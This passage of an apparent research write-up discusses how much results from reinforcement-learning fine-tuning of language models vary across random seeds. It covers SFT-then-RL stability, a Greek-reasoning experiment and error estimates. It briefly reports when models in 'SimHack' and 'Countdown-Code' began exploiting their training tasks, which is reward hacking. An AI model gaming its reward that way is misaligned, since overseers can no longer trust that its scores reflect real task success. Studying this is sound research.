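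Onset times varied between repeated runs in *SimHack*, which fits this expectation. Six models in *Countdown-Code* learned no exploit from RL alone. If each model had only one run, this variation makes its result weak evidence that it would not learn an exploit under another seed, though the six results together suggest that exploitation was not the usual outcome.

Other behaviours can vary less or more across seeds than accuracy does. In the Greek experiment, accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the three models. All three reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The share of reasoning in Greek was near its maximum and so had little room to vary, and an attack success rate near 0% or 100% would look stable for the same reason. The rate of missing answer lines varied much more widely than accuracy, from 3% to 41%.

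Small safety effects are the hardest to distinguish from variation across seeds. SCOPE's two-point fall in attack avoidance had a standard error of 3.9 points from testing alone, and a standard deviation of 3 points between RL runs would raise that error to 4.9 points.

### Does more imitation make training steadier?

A longer SFT stage could plausibly reduce variation across seeds by making early success in RL depend less on luck. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, there is only a 39% chance that its first 500 rollouts include any success, so one run may start learning immediately while another learns nothing for a long time. At a success rate of 5%, nearly every run has early successes to learn from.

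SFT also introduces variation, however, and RL may preserve or remove it. The Greek study provides tentative evidence that RL can remove some. In one model, RL cut the share of missing answer lines from 24% to 2.5%, the same defect that had varied so much between SFT seeds. Nobody ran RL from each of the three SFT models, so it is unknown whether their scores would have converged.

Low variation isn't always good news either. RL runs from a heavily over-trained model might agree closely only because none of them improves.

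The ServiceNow errors on MiniWoB++ are 3.5 points for RL alone and about 2 for SFT followed by RL, but they describe testing within a seed, so they don't show whether SFT makes training more stable across seeds. To measure that, researchers would need the scores of all ten RL trials from each switch point, preferably from more than one SFT run.
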